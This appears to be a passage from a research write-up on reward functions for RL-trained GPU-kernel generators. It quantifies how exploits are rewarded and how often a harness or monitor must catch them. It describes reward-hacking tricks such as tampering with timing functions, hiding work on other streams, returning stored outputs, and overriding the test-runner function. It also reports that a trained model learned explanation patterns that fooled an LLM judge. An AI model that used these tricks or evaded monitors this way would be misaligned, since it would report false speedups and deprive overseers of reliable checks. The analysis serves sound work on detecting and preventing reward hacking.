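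NVIDIA's results support setting the threshold task by task. Across the benchmark's workloads, speedup over PyTorch and distance from the hardware limit were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were 10 times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than 10 times the hardware's minimum time.

*SOL-ExecBench* scores kernels by their position between a baseline and the limit. With T_b for the baseline's time and T_k for the kernel's, the score is

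S = (T_b − T_limit) / [(T_k − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5 and one at the limit scores 1. As a training reward, this would work like a separate cap for each task, since an exploit whose reported time stays above the limit could gain at most 0.5 over the baseline. Below the limit, however, the score can rise far above 1. With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a reported time of 10 microseconds scores 5, and a time of 1 scores 50. Anyone using the formula for training would have to clip or reject such values.

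NVIDIA's team treats a time below the limit as an "audit signal" that prompts a check for hacking and a check of the limit itself. Two other benchmarks use related limits. CUDABench has a score based on the roofline model, and *CANN Bench* (2026) compares kernels for neural processing units with hardware and algorithmic limits. All three are benchmarks, so they don't show how a model would respond to such a threshold in training.

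A hardware limit can only expose exploits with impossibly short measured times. About half of the submissions that *SOL-ExecBench* rejected for hacking tampered with the timing functions, hid work on other streams or returned stored outputs. These tricks can bring the measured time close to zero, so a limit might have caught many of them. Most of the rest used reduced precision, which usually gives a believable speedup. *SOL-ExecBench* caught the exploits with runtime checks and a language-model judge, and doesn't report how many of them ran faster than the limit.

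### How algebra beats the limit

The diagonal-matrix task shows how these limits can flag a legitimate kernel as impossibly fast. An A100 can do 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the reference's 137 billion operations take at least 7.0 milliseconds. If the reference ran exactly at that limit, CUDA-L1's 64x speedup would mean a time of 0.11 milliseconds, well below the roofline minimum.

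The calculation used the number of operations in the reference, which the kernel didn't perform. The kernel's own limit is the time needed to read B and write the result, which is 0.086 milliseconds, the same as for the ReLU. The measured speedup is consistent with that limit, so it is possible on this hardware.

*SOL-ExecBench* acknowledges this weakness. Its software uses only the shapes of the arrays, not their values, so it can't detect that most of the diagonal matrix is zeros and may miss algebraic shortcuts. CUDA Agent's 24x solution for a matrix multiplication and sum could beat a limit of this kind for the same reason.

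A safer limit would leave out the arithmetic and count only the time needed to read each required input once and write each output once. The diagonal-matrix kernel satisfies this limit, but the threshold is much looser for tasks dominated by arithmetic. For an ordinary multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the memory limit is 0.13 milliseconds and the arithmetic limit is 7.0 milliseconds, so an exploit could produce a reported speedup of about 50x without crossing the memory limit.

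Even the arithmetic limit depends on the precision used. An A100's peak rate is eight times as high in TF32 mode, which lowers the limit from 7.0 milliseconds to 0.88. If the rules allow TF32, the limit has to use the higher rate, or it will flag legitimate kernels. A kernel can also beat the memory limit if a small input is still in the GPU's cache from the previous run, because reading from cache is faster than reading from main memory. *SOL-ExecBench* clears the cache before each timed run.

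CUDA-L1's 120x solution returns zeros prepared in advance, so it could run faster than memory bandwidth allows for a kernel that writes the output on each run. Such a kernel would have to move about 103 MB, which takes 0.066 milliseconds on the same A100. Flagging the solution would be useful even though its answer is correct, because the flag would lead someone to the faulty task.

So a time below the limit can come from an exploit, a clever kernel, a badly calculated limit or a broken task. An automatic −1 is right only for an exploit. People can't review every case during training, but the flagged kernel could be left out of its group. An exploit would then get no reward, and training wouldn't discourage a clever kernel before someone had read its code.

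## One exploit scored under each reward function

The earlier examples used different groups of kernels, so the reward designs are hard to compare. This section scores the same eight kernels under each design. Four fail the correctness test, three are legitimate kernels with speedups of 0.8x, 1.0x and 1.5x, and the last is an exploit that passes every check with an apparent speedup of 18x, the artificial speedup from CUDA-L1's early training. MusaCoder and the Triton training of *AMDKernelVault* also use groups of eight.

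Some designs need values that their papers don't publish or that the example leaves open. An asterisk in the table marks the rows with such illustrative assumptions:

- CUDA-L1 clips with a rolling mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so speedups count only up to 1.8x.
- MusaCoder's speed bonus has a weight of 1 and stops at 3x.
- CUDA Agent's two baselines are equally fast, so the 1.5x kernel reaches the top level.
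- Makora and CUDAPERF see the same speedups as everyone else, although they measure them against torch.compile and a CPU.
- The four incorrect kernels compile, which earns 0.4 from AMD's reward, but they fail every test, which earns −1 from MusaCoder and −2 from CUDAPERF.

Under Dr. Kernel's formula without the cap, each failure earns 0 and the other four kernels earn 1.8, 2.0, 2.5 (the 1.5x kernel) and 19 (the exploit). A kernel's leave-one-out advantage is its reward minus the average of the other seven. For the exploit, that average is 6.3/7, or 0.9, so its advantage is 18.1. For the 1.5x kernel, the average is 22.8/7, or 3.26, so its advantage is −0.76. With the cap, the exploit earns 4, which lowers its advantage to 3.1 and raises the 1.5x kernel's to 1.39.

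The table gives both forms of advantage for every reward. The plain advantage is seven eighths of the leave-one-out figure.

| Reward function | Reward: 1.5x kernel | Reward: exploit | Leave-one-out: 1.5x kernel | Leave-one-out: exploit | Standardised: 1.5x kernel | Standardised: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 1.8 | 18.3 | −1.16 | 17.7 | −0.17 | 2.63 |
| Dr. Kernel without its cap | 2.5 | 19 | −0.76 | 18.1 | −0.11 | 2.61 |
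| Dr. Kernel | 2.5 | 4 | 1.39 | 3.1 | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| TritonRL, speed reward for the plan | 1.5 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.53 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| CUDA-L1, rolling clip* | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.61 | 2.46 | 1.28 | 1.97 |
| Makora* | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| *DRTriton*, run with GRPO | 1.41 | 3.89 | 0.60 | 3.44 | 0.42 | 2.41 |
| CUDAPERF* | 0.58 | 4 | 1.20 | 5.11 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| *AMDKernelVault** | 1.53 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 2.15 |
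| CUDA Agent* | 3 | 3 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| AutoTriton | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MusaCoder, 18x accepted* | 1.5 | 3 | 1.36 | 3.07 | 0.83 | 1.87 |
| MusaCoder, 18x rejected* | 1.5 | −1 | 1.93 | −0.93 | 1.59 | −0.77 |

The leave-one-out columns depend on the scale of each reward, so they are only comparable within a row. The standardised columns are comparable between rows, but Dr. Kernel, TritonRL and AMD's training don't standardise, and CUDA Agent uses a critic instead of a group. The *DRTriton* row uses the reward from a comparison that trained with GRPO instead of the paper's own algorithm. In that comparison, a correct kernel earned 1 plus a function of its speedup, and the row assumes this function is the natural logarithm, which the paper uses elsewhere. The CUDAPERF row leaves out the penalty for unsteady timings and the reward for predicted speed.

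The Dr. Kernel rows leave out a reward term that Liu and colleagues added later, the share of GPU time spent in a kernel's own code. If that share were 100% for all four correct kernels, each of their rewards would rise by 1. The advantage would then be 3.67 for the exploit and 1.96 for the 1.5x kernel.

Training discourages the best honest kernel only in the two rows with an uncapped raw speedup. Under Kevin's formula, the 1.5x kernel's reward drops below the group's average once the exploit's reported speedup exceeds 9.9x. If the reward were 1 plus the natural logarithm of the speedup, the reported speedup would have to be nearly 1,200x for that to happen.

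Under standardised advantages, Dr. Kernel's cap lowers the exploit's advantage by only about a quarter, from 2.61 to 1.90. The honest kernel's advantage changes more, from −0.11 to 0.85. It would have been 1.66 if the harness had caught the exploit and given it 0, so the cap recovers a little over half of what the honest kernel lost to the exploit. For a project that standardises, the cap's clearest benefit is that training no longer pushes down good honest work. Without the division by the standard deviation, the cap also removes five sixths of the push towards the exploit.

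### When every honest kernel fails

If the three honest kernels also fail, in the same way as the other four, the exploit is the only success. Its standardised advantage is then √7, or 2.65, under every reward in the table except MusaCoder's when it rejects the 18x speedup. Without dividing by the standard deviation, a cap still matters, because the exploit's leave-one-out advantage is 18.3 with Kevin's uncapped formula and 4 with Dr. Kernel's capped one.

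Partial credit for failures weakens this result only slightly. If three of the seven failures pass four out of five tests, MusaCoder gives each of them −0.1 instead of −1, and the exploit's standardised advantage is 2.50 with the cap and 2.64 without it.

In the first group, the exploit's advantage stayed low mostly because the honest kernels succeeded. Under AutoTriton's reward, which ignores speed, the three honest successes reduced that advantage from 2.65 to 1.00. No cap in the table reduces it as much when the honest kernels fail.

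### An exploit that reports 1.4x

An exploit might also produce only a modest speedup. For example, a kernel that lowers numerical precision might have a measured speedup of 1.4x, less than the best legitimate kernel in the group. None of the caps affects a speedup that small, not even the illustrative 1.8x for CUDA-L1, so Dr. Kernel's advantages are the same with or without the cap. The exploit's advantage is 1.5, and the 1.5x kernel's is 1.61.

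Every design in the table gives this exploit between 84% and 100% of the best honest kernel's advantage. AutoTriton gives it 100%, as does CUDA Agent, whose top reward level starts just above 1.05x. An exploit at 1.4x barely raises the average reward, so it has little effect on the other kernels' advantages. It is harmful because training reinforces it about as strongly as real optimization, and a 1.4x speedup wouldn't prompt anyone to look at the code.

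### How many exploits the harness has to catch

A harness that catches some exploits changes the comparison, because cheating becomes a gamble. Let E be the reward for an exploit that passes, F the reward for one that is caught, and H the reward for the honest alternative. If the harness catches a share d, an exploit earns (1 − d)E + dF on average. That is less than H when

d > (E − H) / (E − F)

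This is the break-even detection rate. With the 1.5x kernel as the alternative and nothing for a caught exploit, it is

- (18.3 − 1.8)/18.3, or 90%, under Kevin's reward
- (4 − 2.5)/4, or 37.5%, under Dr. Kernel's
- (2.9 − 1.53)/2.9, or 47%, under AMD's.

AMD's figure rises to 55% if a caught exploit keeps the 0.4 for code that compiles.

A model that can write a correct 1.5x kernel every time is unusual, though. Suppose that honest attempts pass with probability q, and that failed attempts and caught exploits both earn 0. The condition becomes

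d > 1 − q · H/E

AutoTriton's requirement of 1 − q is the special case in which an exploit and an honest success receive the same reward. A cap helps by bringing H/E closer to 1, but even at 1 the harness still has to catch a share 1 − q of exploits. Lowering that share further would require rewarding honest kernels more than exploits. A reward based only on the test result and the reported speedup can't do that when the exploit has the higher reported speedup.

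The next table adds a penalty of −1 for caught exploits, while honest failures still earn 0.

| Reward | Honest kernel always passes: caught earns 0 | Caught earns −1 | Passes half the time: caught earns 0 | Caught earns −1 | Never passes: caught earns 0 | Caught earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Dr. Kernel | 37.5% | 30% | 69% | 55% | 100% | 80% |
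| *AMDKernelVault* | 47% | 35% | 74% | 55% | 100% | 74% |
| Correctness only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 100% | 50% |

If the model never succeeds honestly and caught exploits carry no penalty, the harness must catch 100% of exploits to remove the incentive to cheat, whatever the reward function. If it misses one in a thousand, cheating still earns slightly more on average than failing honestly.

The same penalty has much less effect under Kevin's reward, because −1 is small next to 18.3. The penalty would have to be about −26 to bring Kevin's 90% down to the 37.5% that Dr. Kernel gets from its cap. A cap therefore makes a penalty of ordinary size effective, which is a better argument for capping than the cap's effect on the exploit alone.

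These rates compare average rewards, which is appropriate when advantages aren't standardised, but Kevin standardises them. In the eight-kernel group, the exploit's advantage under Kevin's reward is 2.80 higher than the 1.5x kernel's when the exploit passes and 2.57 lower when the harness catches it. The two balance at a detection rate of 52%, well below 90%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the exploit's lead in groups where its reward is very large, so it acts as a partial cap.

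Falling behind the best honest kernel also doesn't mean that training discourages the exploit. With Dr. Kernel's reward, the exploit's average advantage in the eight-kernel group is

3.1 · (1 − d) − 0.9 · d = 3.1 − 4d

which stays positive until the harness catches 77.5%. Between 37.5% and 77.5%, training reinforces both kernels, only the honest one more. Leaving caught exploits out of the group, instead of scoring them 0, removes the negative term. The exploit's average advantage is then positive at any detection rate below 100%.

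### Experiments that varied the reward

Most experiments on the shape of the reward, including the comparisons by Dai and colleagues and in *DRTriton*, have not counted exploits. *DRTriton* checks for fake kernels by replacing each kernel with one that does nothing, to see whether the answer depends on it, but it doesn't report how often kernels failed this check under each reward. TritonRL's comparison of rewards for plan and code comes closest, but every speed reward in it had the same cap.

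Work on ordinary programs has the same gap. *RLPF* (2026) trained a model on running time as well as correctness. In single-seed runs, 36.6% of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline under a correctness-only reward, compared with 15.0% under the full reward. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) replaced a pass-or-fail reward with partial credit, once in steps and once on a logarithmic scale, and neither version improved the final solve rate. According to the paper, the stepped version didn't help because it is just an average of pass-or-fail rewards at different thresholds, so it contains no new information. Caps and logarithms similarly rescale a speedup without adding evidence that it is real.

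The closest experimental match to the break-even arithmetic used LeetCode programming problems rather than kernels. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on these problems with GRPO and standardised advantages. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus another 3 if it passed all the tests. The model could cheat by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests, and without a monitor it ended up doing so in all ten runs.

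Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors of known accuracy by flipping the true labels at random. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3, cheating earns 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25, given a solve rate of 35% and a false alarm on a tenth of honest attempts. For a monitor of accuracy a and a solve rate of q, honest work comes out ahead when

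a > 1 − q/2

which is 82.5% here. Without false alarms, a monitor would only have to catch 65% of the cheating. The eight-kernel figures ignore false alarms, so they are too optimistic for any harness that sometimes punishes honest kernels. At 70% accuracy cheating should win, with 1.4 against 0.65. Wong and colleagues report that performance after training was in line with this kind of comparison.

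The effect of the penalty's size also fits the arithmetic. The penalties tested were half, one and two times the reward for correctness. At half, a cheating answer that the monitor catches still earns 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, more than the 1.55 that an honest attempt averages even with no false alarms. So cheating is the better strategy even if the monitor catches every case, and the light penalties did not reduce hacking. Heavier penalties worked better, but when the penalty was twice the correctness reward and grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated and the model learned to return only wrong answers.

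Even without a monitor, easier problems that raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49% cut the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. An undetected cheat earned the full 3.5 on both sets of problems, so comparing rewards can't explain the difference, but comparing advantages may. In a group of 16 where all the code compiles, a first cheat has a standardised advantage of 1.73 alongside three honest successes and 0.88 alongside eight. Honest kernels lowered the exploit's advantage in the same way under AutoTriton's reward, which suggests that training on tasks the model can partly solve provides some of the protection people expect from a cap.

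Wong and colleagues also changed the shape of the reward by giving partial credit for the share of tests passed. They measured hacking under this reward but got no clear results.

A task of writing short biographies gave a much clearer result. The model's reward combined the number of factual claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supported, and the quality of the writing. With equal weights, the supported share rose from 23% to 49% during training. When the number of claims counted double and nothing else changed, the share fell to 11% because the model padded its biographies with invented facts. The reward for the number of claims was capped at 15, and the model reached the cap. This is good evidence that the weights in a reward can decide whether a model cheats, although writing biographies is very different from writing GPU kernels.

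In their third task, cheating earned less than an honest success. No cap in the kernel projects ensures this for a fast exploit. A correct medical answer earned 1, and agreeing with a patient's wrong guess earned 0.5. The model still learned to agree. Half of the patients' guesses were right, so always agreeing earned an average of 0.75, while the base model answered about 25% of the questions correctly on its own.

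### A detection rate that doesn't stay put

The figures for the eight kernels describe a single training step, with a fixed chance of catching an exploit. They don't show how exploits spread over training. As exploits become more common, they raise the group's average, enter later prompts and replace the honest kernels that had been limiting them.

The fixed chance of detection is probably the weakest assumption. Wong and colleagues replaced the simulated monitors with real ones, a language-model judge and a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and most runs ended in hacking. For the probe, this was predictable from the arithmetic. It needed to catch about 75% of the cheating, but on test data it caught 51% and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest answers.

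But a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had started out at least as accurate. The simulated errors were random, whereas the real ones followed patterns that the model could learn. For example, the judge was slightly more likely to miss a cheat when an explanation followed the code, and in runs with the judge, the share of cheating answers with such explanations rose from 5% to 29%. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers, so a second judge of the same kind is only a partial check.

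A kernel harness is likely to be worse than a judge in this respect, because most of its checks give the same result every time. If it catches 60% of a model's exploits, it may always catch some tricks and never catch others. Once training has favoured the tricks that pass, the detection rate is close to zero, whatever it was at the start. Under Dr. Kernel's reward, such an exploit then earns 4 every time, and the 37.5% figure no longer applies.
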